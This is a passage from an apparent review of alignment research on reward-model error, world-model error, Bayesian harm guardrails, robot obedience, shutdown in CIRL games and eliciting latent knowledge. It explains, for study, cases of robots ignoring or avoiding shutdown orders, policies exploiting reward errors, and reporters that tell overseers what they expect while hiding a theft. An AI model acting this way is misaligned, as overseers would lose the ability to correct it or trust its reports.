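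Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound that takes into account how hard the policy optimizes. They assume that training multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(β × learned reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the exact solution when developers penalize drift from the original policy with weight τ = 1/β, so a large β means strong optimization. If r is the learned reward and h the true one,

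regret ≤ (β/2) × C × Var(h − r).

The variance measures the error on the outputs that people labeled. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of an output's probability under the trained policy to its probability in the labeled data. (Strictly, C also covers policies trained on any blend of r and h, and regret here includes the penalty for drift.) Low error therefore limits regret if the labeled data give enough weight to everything the trained policy is likely to produce.

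Dandapanthula and colleagues illustrate the bound with a model that has one good output, with a true reward of 0, and several bad ones, with a true reward of −1. The learned reward is right about the good output but gives the bad ones a positive score. Suppose that score is 1, and the original model produces bad outputs 0.1 percent of the time. The mean squared error on its outputs is then only 0.004. After training, the share of bad outputs is 0.3 percent with β = 1, 13 percent with β = 5 and 96 percent with β = 10, although the error on the labeled data is the same in all three cases. With β = 10, the bound is 19, well above the actual regret of about 1.6, but its coverage factor of about 957 correctly indicates that missing coverage is the cause.

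Labeling more of the original model's outputs helps little. Suppose there are 100 different bad outputs, each label corrects the score of only one output, and β is 10. Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem then implies that even after 71,000 such labels, there is a 95 percent chance that the trained policy will produce bad outputs more than 70 percent of the time. Their alternative, envelope sampling, picks outputs to label according to the highest probability each could have under any plausible reward. About 1,540 labels chosen this way would correct all 100 scores with 95 percent probability. They define "plausible" by assuming that the true reward is close to the learned one, which they acknowledge developers typically cannot verify.

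If a reward model scores every answer to a prompt 3 points too high, its squared error rises but no decision changes. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases its regret bounds on the error that remains after subtracting each prompt's average error. The paper compares fitting numerical ratings directly with fitting the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt. When the candidate models can represent these differences correctly but not the overall level for each prompt, and the set of candidates is finite, fitting differences removes the misspecification term from the error bound. The paper also gives an example where fitting differences succeeds and fitting ratings fails. With linear models, neither method is always better, because differences can be harder to estimate precisely.

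### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every output correctly and still work poorly for training. Developers often train language models by policy gradient, which samples outputs and makes those with above-average scores more likely. The size of each adjustment depends on the gaps between scores, which ranking accuracy does not measure.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give answers A and B, and A is better. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both are perfectly accurate because they rank A above B, but the first pushes the policy toward A one-fiftieth as strongly. Multiplying the first model's scores by 50 would fix this simple case, so a fair comparison has to put reward models on the same scale first. Even then, they can differ in how well they separate the outputs a particular policy is likely to produce.

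*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this separation by reward variance, the variance of the scores across outputs sampled from the policy. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward, whether true or learned, by a given amount is at least proportional to 1/(reward variance)^(1/3). If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is 10 times longer.

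They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each output, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate model works because it gives one good output a much higher score than any other. As with the 1,000 responses, ranking the top outputs correctly can matter more than ranking most pairs correctly.

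To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B, using another reward model's scores as the gold reward. Five ordinary reward models were 59 to 66 percent accurate on the policy's own outputs. A sixth was perfectly accurate because it ranked outputs exactly as the gold reward did, but the gaps between its scores were much smaller. Training on it raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the learned models even raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself.

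After one epoch, the correlation with the increase in gold reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 for a measure combining variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy is not a general rule. They note that the relationship varies with the models compared.

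Accuracy matters more as training continues. When the policy trained on a learned reward model, the gold reward leveled off sooner than when the policy trained on the gold reward itself, and it could eventually fall. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score, but its inaccuracy kept the gold reward from rising as much. The best reward model also differed between starting policies, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every system.

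Low variance is less dangerous than an upward error, because a developer can see that training has stalled, whereas a policy that exploits an upward error seems to be improving. Low variance also does no harm when a system samples several responses and returns the one with the highest score, because only their order matters. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. That guarantee can fail when the reward model is even slightly inaccurate, as the model with 99.8 percent accuracy shows.

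### How errors in a world model add up

With a world model, small errors also accumulate over time, because each step of a plan starts from the predicted result of the step before. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how much this can distort the estimated value of a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version for a plan of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step:

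|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R H + ε_T H(H − 1)/4.

V is the policy's true value, and V̂ is its value according to the model. ε_R is the model's largest error in the reward for a step. ε_T is its largest error in the next-state probabilities, measured by summing the absolute differences over all possible next states. Suppose the rewards are exactly right and ε_T is 0.01, so the model misplaces at most half a percentage point of probability at each step.

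| Steps | Highest possible reward | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,498 | 801 |

Planning 10 times as far ahead makes the lemma's bound about 100 times larger. A reward error of 0.01 would add only 1 to the bound at 100 steps, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accordingly describes reward errors as less severe than errors in predicting the next state.

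The lemma's bound at 1,000 steps is larger than any possible error because its proof adds a new error at every step, even after the total exceeds 100 percent of the probability. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t after t steps.

Their bound cannot be improved. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point for each step that it starts upright. Its world model predicts that it will never tip over, but it actually has a 0.5 percent chance of tipping at each step, and no one picks it up. The chance that it is still upright is 61 percent after 100 steps and less than 1 percent after 1,000. On average, its total reward falls short of the prediction by 21 points over 100 steps and by 801 points over 1,000, which are the largest shortfalls the bound allows.

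The plan that looks best in the world model can be worse than the truly best plan by up to twice the bound, because the model may overrate the chosen plan and underrate the best one.

A more serious problem in practice is that the lemma uses the largest error at any state and action, while held-out tests measure average error over the distribution the data came from. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) cites a version that uses average error but adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. ("Objective mismatch" is the gap between training a model to predict and using it to earn reward.) Even a small departure makes the added term large. If the model is perfect on the collected data, the discount factor is 0.9, rewards are at most 1, and the new policy's Kullback–Leibler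 divergence from the old one is 0.01, the bound allows an error of 25, although the total reward cannot exceed 10. Wei and colleagues add that keeping the policies close may defeat the purpose, since developers usually want the new policy to improve on the old one quickly.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose choosing the world model whose worst error about any policy's value is smallest:

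minimize over models M̂: the maximum over policies π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|,

where M is the real environment. They point out that a model can be 99 percent accurate on average but fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. To find such transitions, they train an adversarial policy whose reward is an estimate of the model's error at each step. They then collect real data where that policy goes and retrain the model. This addresses the problem directly, but it requires trying things in the real environment, which may be unacceptable in the situations where mistakes would be most harmful.

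### Models that need only be right about value

Much of what a world model could predict has no effect on reward. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A model that predicts everything must represent the static, but a model can ignore it and still give the correct value for every policy.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this idea precise. Planning methods repeatedly apply the Bellman update, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow:

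new value of s = average of [r(s, a) + γ v(s′)].

Here v(s′) is the current estimate of the next state's value, γ is the discount factor, and the average is over the policy's actions and the model's predictions. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and value function in the set.

Suppose the delivery robot's next move will leave it upright with leaves on its left 30 percent of the time, upright with leaves on its right 60 percent of the time, and tipped over 10 percent of the time. The leaves do not affect its reward. A model that predicts "upright, leaves on the left" with 90 percent probability and "tipped over" with 10 percent gives the right value. But it assigns zero probability to the most common outcome, so its held-out loss is infinite. A second model that assigns the three outcomes probabilities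 of 30, 65 and 5 percent has an almost perfect held-out loss but underestimates the risk of tipping by half. Ordinary model selection would choose the second model, even though it is worse for planning.

Grimm and colleagues prove that maximizing likelihood can fail to select a value-equivalent model even when one is among the candidates, and that requiring equivalence for more policies and value functions leaves fewer models. With 10 states and 4 actions, a transition law has 360 free parameters. Matching the true updates for 4 independent policies and 5 independent value functions leaves at most 200 of them free, and matching them for the same policies and 10 independent value functions leaves only the true law. A developer can therefore reduce the capacity a model needs only by deciding in advance which policies and value functions will matter.

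A value-equivalent model, which needs to capture only what matters for reward, can cause problems for oversight. Suppose people care about a vase in the hallway, but the reward function does not include it. The model can leave out the vase, and an overseer who checks the predicted consequences of a plan will then not see it break. A model trained to predict everything would waste capacity on irrelevant details, such as moving leaves, but might show the broken vase.

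### Acting on several models

A developer can also keep several plausible models and act on their average or on the most pessimistic one. Suppose three reward models score the 1,000 responses from 0 to 1, and one gives the worst response a 1 while the other two give it a 0. That response's average is then 0.33 and its minimum is 0. The best response scores close to 1 on both measures, so either rule selects it. Neither rule helps if all three models make the same mistake, so the benefit depends on whether their errors differ. Researchers have tested such ensembles of reward models experimentally.

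*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that uses this idea to block dangerous actions. The guardrail uses a list of theories, and each theory predicts the observations and the probability that an action causes harm. As in Bayesian model averaging, each theory has a posterior probability, which is its probability given the data. Suppose there are three theories with equal priors, and the guardrail must block any action with more than a 5 percent chance of harm.

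| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.08 | 1% |
| C | 0.02 | 60% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 1.4 percent, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the action, which is a terrible mistake if C is true. A guardrail that uses the most pessimistic theory blocks the action, but without a rule for ignoring absurd theories, it will block almost everything.

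Bengio and colleagues sort the theories from most to least probable. They keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. With α = 0.01, C stays on the list, and with α = 0.05 it does not. They prove that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance predicted by the theories that remain. This holds for every action considered and at every time. With three equal priors and δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.0167, so the guarantee covers the choice of 0.01 but not 0.05.

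The proof works because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, even if the observations depend on one another. For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler rule, in which the upper limit is the harm predicted by the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. In the table this theory is again C. The rule is valid only after enough data, and the theorem does not specify how much. The rule also requires that every theory make different predictions about the observations.

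Both guarantees assume that the list is finite or countable, that it includes the true theory with a prior above zero, and that the guardrail calculates the posteriors exactly. If the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Those theories may predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about harm. If no theory on the robot's list includes ice, even the most pessimistic one may imply that an icy ramp is safe. Learned models are usually misspecified, so this is probably the most important limit on the result. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, so that no single theory has to describe everything correctly.

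Even a complete list of theories can include some that fit the data equally well. An observation may indicate that harm has occurred under one theory, and that someone has recorded harm under another. Both theories predict the same data as long as the recording works. A small enough α is likely to keep both. If tampering with the records is harm under the first theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

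Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails in a simulated game with 10 actions and up to 25 turns. A reward above a set level caused an explosion that ended the game, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. Over 10,000 games, the pessimistic guardrail with a very small α prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action and earned little reward. With moderate values of α, it performed about as well as the guardrail that used the average, sometimes better on both reward and explosions and sometimes worse on both.

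Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit on risk per action was 10 percent, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93 percent chance of causing at least one.

A practical guardrail would have to approximate the posteriors, probably with a neural network, which would introduce new errors that a policy could exploit. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to ensure that an agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

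## Theory: how model complexity affects obedience and honest reporting

Besides using guardrails to limit what an AI system may do, people oversee it by giving it orders and asking it what is happening. A system that infers people's preferences may infer that an order is a mistake, and a system that answers questions may have learned to give the answers people expect. The complexity of the model affects how likely each outcome is.

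### When disobeying an order pays

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders but does not have to follow them. In each round, a human orders one of several actions, and the robot, which remembers all earlier orders, chooses which action to take. The reward for an action a is a weighted sum of its features, θ·φ(a). The human knows the weights θ, but the robot must infer them from the orders. The human chooses orders by the Boltzmann-rational model, except that β now divides the reward, so a larger β means more mistakes.

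Obedience is the probability that the robot does what the human ordered. The autonomy advantage is the expected reward of the robot's action minus the expected reward of the ordered action. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so it can never do better than the person giving the orders.

Suppose a commuter's car can take two routes, worth 1 and 0 to her, and β is 1. She orders the better route 73 percent of the time, so a car that always obeys averages 0.73 per trip. A car that has learned her weights from many past orders can take the better route every time and average 1. Its autonomy advantage is 0.27, and its obedience is only 73 percent.

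Milli and colleagues prove that this works in general if the robot's model of the human is correct. A robot that acts on the average weights implied by its prior and the orders so far never has a negative autonomy advantage. It obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes. After enough orders, it obeys only when the order is the best choice. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from a disobedient robot, but their mistakes also make it take longer for the robot to learn what they want.

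### How a missing feature causes disobedience

Now suppose the car can take three routes, with speeds 0, 1 and 2, and the commuter orders the middle one because it is quiet. The car's reward model has only one feature, speed, with weight w, so the routes score 0, w and 2w. The fastest route is best if w is positive, the slowest is best if w is negative, and all three tie if w is zero. No weight makes the middle route uniquely best, so the car treats the order as a mistake and takes another route.

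Adding a second feature, quietness, solves the problem. Suppose the middle route has a quietness of 1 and the others 0. With a weight of 1 on speed and 2 on quietness, the routes score 0, 3 and 2, and the car obeys.

Milli and colleagues call an order undominated if some choice of feature weights makes it the best action. A robot that infers a reward and maximizes it can follow only undominated orders. Adding a feature lets the robot follow more orders only if the feature adds information. If the car tracked fuel use instead, and fuel use rose in exact proportion to speed, the middle route would be in the middle on both features, and the car would still not follow an order to take it.

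Even an irrelevant feature can make a robot more obedient. If the middle route happens to pass the most bakeries, a car that counts bakeries can explain the commuter's order to take that route by assuming that she likes them. The explanation is wrong, but the car takes the right route. Later orders will show that bakeries do not matter to her.

A robot with more features can generally make sense of more orders. With ten actions and one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best. With nine or more features that take random values, any of the ten actions can be best under some weights, because ten random points in nine or more dimensions are all corners of the shape they form.

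### The simulations and the test for missing features

Milli and colleagues simulated a human and a robot with 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2. They drew the weights from a standard normal distribution at the start of each run, and drew every action's features from the same distribution in each round. With these settings, the human orders the best action roughly half the time. The robot used the weights that made the human's orders so far most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate). Milli and colleagues then removed some of the robot's features or added irrelevant ones.

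| Robot's features | Obedience | Autonomy advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | falls until the robot follows only the best orders | positive |
| Some missing | lower than with the correct features | can be negative |
| Extra, irrelevant ones | higher than with the correct features | positive, with the same eventual maximum |

A robot whose model is missing features can therefore be worse than one that always obeys. A robot with extra features earns less reward early on but eventually learns to ignore them. Milli and colleagues conclude that developers should err on the side of the more complex model.

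They also recommend maximum likelihood because it gives people the benefit of the doubt. After a single order, the robot estimates the weights that make that order most probable. If any weights make the order best, making them larger raises its probability above 50 percent, so the estimated weights must also make it best. The robot needs a limit on the size of the weights, since otherwise they would grow forever. A robot that also uses a prior may refuse the same order if its prior belief that people like speed is strong enough.

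Maximum likelihood also makes the robot robust to a wrong β. The probabilities depend only on θ/β, so a robot that assumes twice the true β infers weights that are twice as large, and the ranking of actions stays the same. This agrees with Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong β does no harm under the Boltzmann model. A robot with a prior lacks this robustness, because the assumed β determines how much the orders count relative to the prior.

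The test for missing features relies on the fact that a robot with no missing features would obey almost any order if it were the first it received. For the first B rounds, the robot obeys every order and checks whether it would have obeyed that order had it come first. If it would have obeyed well below 100 percent of them, it probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying from then on. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate of the person's preferences. With B = 10, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing and just as well when none were.

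However, the test only detects models that are too simple to explain individual orders, and a model can explain each order separately while leaving out half of what matters. With ten actions and nine random features, every order is undominated, so a robot missing one of the ten features people care about always passes. A robot with ten features would also pass if people cared about twenty.

The standard selection criteria can also remove features that obedience requires. Suppose the car has received 1,000 orders, β is 1 and the commuter's weight on speed is 1, but quietness affected only two of her orders, both for a middle route. The speed-only model gives each of those two orders a probability of 24 percent, so adding quietness can raise the log-likelihood by at most about 1.4 per order, or 2.8 in total. BIC requires a gain of 3.45 for an extra parameter with 1,000 observations. Selecting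 by BIC would therefore drop quietness, and the car would refuse the orders that depended on it. AIC requires a gain of only 1 and could keep the feature. Neither criterion accounts for the fact that a missing feature leads to disobedience, while an extra one mostly slows learning.

However, more obedience is not always better for the person. Ana's late-night cake orders are a systematic mistake, unlike the simulated human's random ones. A robot with a feature for "cake at night" would infer that she likes it and keep serving it, although she could still change her order.

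### What happens when the error is in the reward function itself

Missing features are only one way for a robot's model to be wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies robots whose reward function contains a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which a robot tries to maximize a human's reward without knowing exactly what it is.)

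In Carey's games, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one. The risky option is worth 2 or −50 to the human with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In 10 percent of cases, the robot's reward function has a sign error that makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. A robot with this error prefers the risky option whatever the human says. The error coincides with a risky option worth −50 in 5 percent of cases, which lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5, more than all the other cases can raise it.

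Carey then adds a shutdown order, which the human can give after the robot has chosen the risky option but before the damage occurs.

| How shutdown works | What the faulty robot does when the risk is bad | Can the human come out ahead on average? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | ignores the order | no |
| Developers hard-code obedience to the order | shuts down | yes, by 0.9 |
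| Hard-coded, but the robot can avoid the place where the order works | avoids it | no |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | shuts down, but so does a working robot | no, the average is 0 |
| The same, with a shutdown reward equal to what the robot expects from continuing | shuts down if avoidance costs a little, avoids the order if avoidance pays a little | only if avoidance has a cost |

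Milli and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the robot draws correct conclusions from the human's orders, so it does not apply here. Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount rate can cause the same problem. He argues that safety should depend on one small module that developers can verify, such as a working shutdown mechanism, rather than on an entire reward function and prior being correct.

Adding candidate reward functions could fix the sign error, though adding features would not. Suppose the faulty robot gave a 10 percent probability to its reward function having the wrong sign, and that the human gives the wrong order 1 percent of the time. A shutdown order would then raise the probability of a −50 outcome from 5 to 84 percent. The robot's expected reward from continuing would be about −38, so it would shut down. But Carey points out that the robot would have to be uncertain about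 everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable.

The games show that a robot can ignore a shutdown order, but not how often it would. If the fault rate were 1 percent instead of 10, the human would gain on average even without a shutdown order, though the faulty robot would still ignore one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) frames the disagreement as whether this conditional obedience is a feature or a bug. It is a feature if the model is right, but shutdown orders are meant for cases in which the model is wrong.

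A later paper, *Human Control* (2023), states the requirements more exactly. It proves that a CIRL agent will not keep running when a vigilant human would shut it down, provided that, among other conditions, the agent controls whether it shuts down, the human does not request shutdown unnecessarily, and the agent knows what the human has observed. The last condition can easily fail when an operator sees a warning that never reaches the system.

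### Two ways to answer a question

People can give useful orders only if they know what is going on. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a system that guards a diamond. Its world model, which they call the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what a camera will show. The system then searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those plans may let a thief take the diamond and put a fake picture in front of the camera.

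The predictor probably has to represent the theft somewhere in its internal calculations to predict that video correctly. Such information, which the predictor uses but does not show in its output, is called its latent knowledge. Developers could train a second model, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases that people understand well enough to label.

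Two very different reporters would do well on this training:

- **The direct translator** finds the part of the predictor that represents the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that answer.

The translator and the simulator agree whenever people can tell what happened. If a thief fools the camera perfectly, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, while the simulator's is that it is safe. Held-out data cannot distinguish the two models if it includes only cases people can judge.

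Labeling errors make the situation worse. Suppose tricks fool people into mislabeling 1 percent of the cases. The simulator reproduces those mistakes and scores 100 percent, while the translator scores 99 percent. A developer who picks the reporter with the higher held-out accuracy would then pick the simulator, which does not report tricks that fool people.

Better labels help only up to a point. AI assistants could explain more of the predictor's reasoning to the people who label the cases, which would expose a reporter that imitates unassisted humans. But Christiano and colleagues argue that training a network to predict may take far fewer resources than producing explanations that people understand. A future system might predict how proteins fold long before anyone has the resources to train one that explains why. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed human available and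 still miss tricks that only the predictor's knowledge would reveal.

### When simplicity favors the wrong reporter

Since the data do not distinguish the translator from the simulator, Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would favor the translator. A penalty on complexity seems promising at first, because the simulator has to contain a model of how people think, whereas the translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones.

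The translator may get larger as the predictor grows, while the simulator of human thinking stays the same size. If the simulator needs 10 million parameters and the translator needs 1 percent as many as the predictor, the translator will be larger than the simulator once the predictor exceeds 1 billion parameters.

| Predictor's parameters | Translator | Simulator | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
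| 100 million | 1 million | 10 million | translator |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 10 million | tie |
| 100 billion | 1 billion | 10 million | simulator |

These numbers are invented, and no one knows how the length of the dictionary grows. The dictionary could stay short if large predictors use concepts similar to ours. But if a predictor represents a room as trillions of particles, even "How many people are in the room?" may need a long translation. In the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, simplicity hardly distinguishes the true explanation from bad ones, whereas here it may clearly favor the wrong reporter.

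Christiano and colleagues consider a penalty on computation more hopeful than a penalty on complexity. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the translator can reuse that work, while the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. The translator's advantage could grow with the size of the predictor. It disappears if the reasoning is easy in all the training cases, because the simulator then needs only a small, fixed amount of computation while the translator still has to search a huge predictor. Developers would need training cases in which human-style reasoning takes a lot of computation and translation saves more time than any shortcut within the simulator. Christiano and colleagues say they cannot rule out such a dataset.

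They also consider other penalties. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* covers further ideas from a public contest. The center, which Christiano founded, received 197 proposals and awarded 32 main prizes.

| Proposal | Why it might favor the translator | How the simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize use of the predictor's later results | The translator can stop once the predictor has located the diamond, but the simulator needs the final video. | If a thief disables the camera before stealing anything, the predictor can tell what people will believe before it can tell what will happen. |
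| Penalize reporters that work with many predictors | The translator depends on one predictor's internal details. | The simulator can check for that predictor and answer with nonsense if it finds another. |
| Check for consistency across many cases | The simulator may tell conflicting stories about similar cases. | It may find stories that pass every check people can make. |
| Require similar answers when the predictor's internal states are similar | The simulator's answer changes abruptly when a trick becomes just too fast for the camera. | The predictor may store facts like sentences, in which adding "not" changes everything, so the translator's answers also jump. |
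| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | The compressed state might hold the facts but too little detail to work out what people will believe. | The compression may itself work by simulating people's beliefs. |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually larger predictors | Small updates might keep an honest reporter honest. | A predictor may switch to a new way of predicting, for which simulation is easier to add than translation. |

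These counterexamples are thought experiments. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find even one plausible way it could fail, however unlikely. Some of the failures depend on strong assumptions. For instance, the Alignment Research Center says it is unclear whether a compressor could feasibly simulate people's beliefs as the counterexample requires.

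A proposal with a counterexample may therefore still work on real systems. Christiano and colleagues describe two reasons people give for optimism. Reporters trained on easy questions may generalize to answering hard ones honestly, or developers may be able to rely on weaker systems, whose work people can check, until someone finds a better method. Both hopes are reasonable, but high accuracy on questions people can already answer is not evidence for the first, since the simulator would be just as accurate.

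Choosing a better world model does not automatically improve oversight. A larger predictor may detect a theft that a smaller one would miss, and no reporter can translate what the predictor does not represent. But the larger predictor may also be harder to translate, and its accuracy in predicting video does not show whether people will learn what it has detected.

### Modeling what the overseer believes

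A model of human beliefs is dangerous when a reporter presents those beliefs as facts, but it can also help developers interpret people's feedback. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of a simulated robot hand that learned to hover in front of a ball. On video, the hand sometimes looked as if it had grasped the ball, so people rewarded it. A developer who knew what these people believed could conclude that they valued grasping, not hovering.

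Lang and Forré assume that people evaluate behavior by adding up its features, each with its own reward weight R:

- true value = Σ R(feature) × how strongly the feature is present
- feedback = Σ R(feature) × how strongly the person believes it is present.

A human belief model specifies the features, how strongly each is present in any behavior, how strongly the person believes it is present in what they observe, and which reward weights are possible. It is a kind of human model that describes mistakes about what happened rather than mistakes in choosing.

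A simplified version of one of their examples, with invented numbers, shows the benefit. A reviewer values working code at 3 and a security vulnerability at −5.

| Program | Vulnerability | What the reviewer believes | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | none | 3 |
| B | hidden | none | 3 |
| C | obvious | present | −2 |

If the developer has only A and B and assumes that the reviewer saw everything, the vulnerability appears to have a value of 0. With a correct belief model, the developer can see that the feedback on B contains no information about vulnerabilities, so their value could be anything, even +5. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty "ambiguity". Formally, it is the set of all changes to the true value function that would leave all the feedback the same. A belief model with no ambiguity is complete.

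Adding program C removes the ambiguity. The belief model now gives the correct value of −5, even though the reviewer still misjudges B. Without a belief model, the developer has to reconcile a score of 3 for one vulnerable program with −2 for another. A least-squares fit would set the value of a vulnerability at −2.5, half its true value.

### Why a richer belief model may be enough

No one can write down exactly what a reviewer believes, or even list all the features they care about. Lang and Forré therefore don't require the developer to have the true belief model, only a complete model that covers it. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the other allows. Any reward weights that match the feedback under the complete covering model then give the correct true values.

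Richer models are more likely to achieve covering, since a model with more features and fewer restrictions can reproduce more combinations. But Lang and Forré prove that a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. A developer who makes the model richer to ensure that it includes the truth may therefore be unable to identify the truth from the feedback.

They illustrate this with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The hand gets a reward for pressing when it is over the button. The evaluator watches from below and cannot see how far up the grid the hand and the button are. The hand and the button can be arranged in 16 ways, but the evaluator cares only about their positions relative to each other, which leaves three kinds of arrangement. Everyone knows in advance that only pressing can earn a reward.

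| Belief model | Free reward values | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| True model, with three kinds of arrangement | 3 | none |
| All 16 arrangements, but mirror images and rotations must have equal rewards | 3 | none |
| All 16 arrangements, with any rewards | 16 | some |

Both models with 16 arrangements cover the true one, but only the model with the symmetry restriction is complete. Without the restriction, adding 1 to the reward for pressing in one arrangement and subtracting 1 in its upside-down mirror image would leave the feedback unchanged, because the two arrangements look the same from below and the changes cancel out. The restriction rules this out by assuming something about the evaluator that the feedback could not have shown. This is a modest example of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say are unavoidable.

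In practice, Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a foundation model, a large general-purpose network. Human concepts might be expressible as weighted sums of the network's internal activity. They are encouraged by sparse autoencoders, tools that break a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The same weighted sums would also have to reproduce people's beliefs about what they observe, including false ones. They present no experiments, and the main version of their theory assumes that people can report exact numerical values.

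The proposal also depends on something close to the direct translator, because the developer has to know which features are really present to apply the inferred weights. If the network's feature for "vulnerability" actually tracks "vulnerability that a reviewer would notice", the system will still produce vulnerabilities that a reviewer would miss.

### When added complexity helps

Whether a richer model improves oversight depends on which model gets richer and on how the system handles questions its data leave open. The example of the car that weighs speed and quietness shows why the second point matters. The order for the middle route fits a weight of 1 on speed and 2 on quietness, but it also fits −1 and 2, meaning the commuter dislikes speed. This ambiguity does little harm while the car waits for orders, and it even makes the car more obedient, because the car can make sense of her next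 order either way. But it makes the car less reliable when no one is giving orders. If the car has to choose between two equally quiet routes on its own, it may take the slow one.

Extra features in a reward model are therefore safest when the system defers to people or asks them about whatever remains uncertain. In the coding example, a system that instead picks any reward matching the feedback on programs A and B may pick one that favors vulnerabilities, even though a richer belief model correctly leaves their value uncertain. A system that assumed the worst about open questions would avoid vulnerabilities, but it would also avoid many harmless things that no one has evaluated.

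Extra complexity in a world model has no such built-in tendency toward caution. It can improve predictions but also make the honest reporter harder to learn, and developers cannot detect this by collecting more of the same human labels. For reward and belief models, by contrast, the right additional observation can settle the question, as program C did. Developers get more from a richer model if they also collect cases in which its extra features make a difference and people can see what happened.

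## Tests on simulated and real human choices

According to the theory, inferring what people want requires an assumption about their mistakes. The theory doesn't establish how much error a wrong assumption causes in practice, or whether a flexible model can learn the mistakes from data. Researchers can answer both questions with simulations, because they program the person's preferences and mistakes and can compare the inferred reward with the true one. Records of real choices are more realistic, but researchers can usually use them only to measure how well a model predicts what people do.

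### Learning biases instead of assuming them

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated people moving through 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried positive or negative rewards. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. One simulated person was optimal, and five had a bias:

- A naive procrastinator stopped at a small reward on the way to a large one.
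- A sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route around it.
- A myopic person never noticed distant rewards.
- An overconfident person underestimated the chance of slipping.
- An underconfident person overestimated it.

Shah and colleagues also made a noisy version of each, for 12 people in all.

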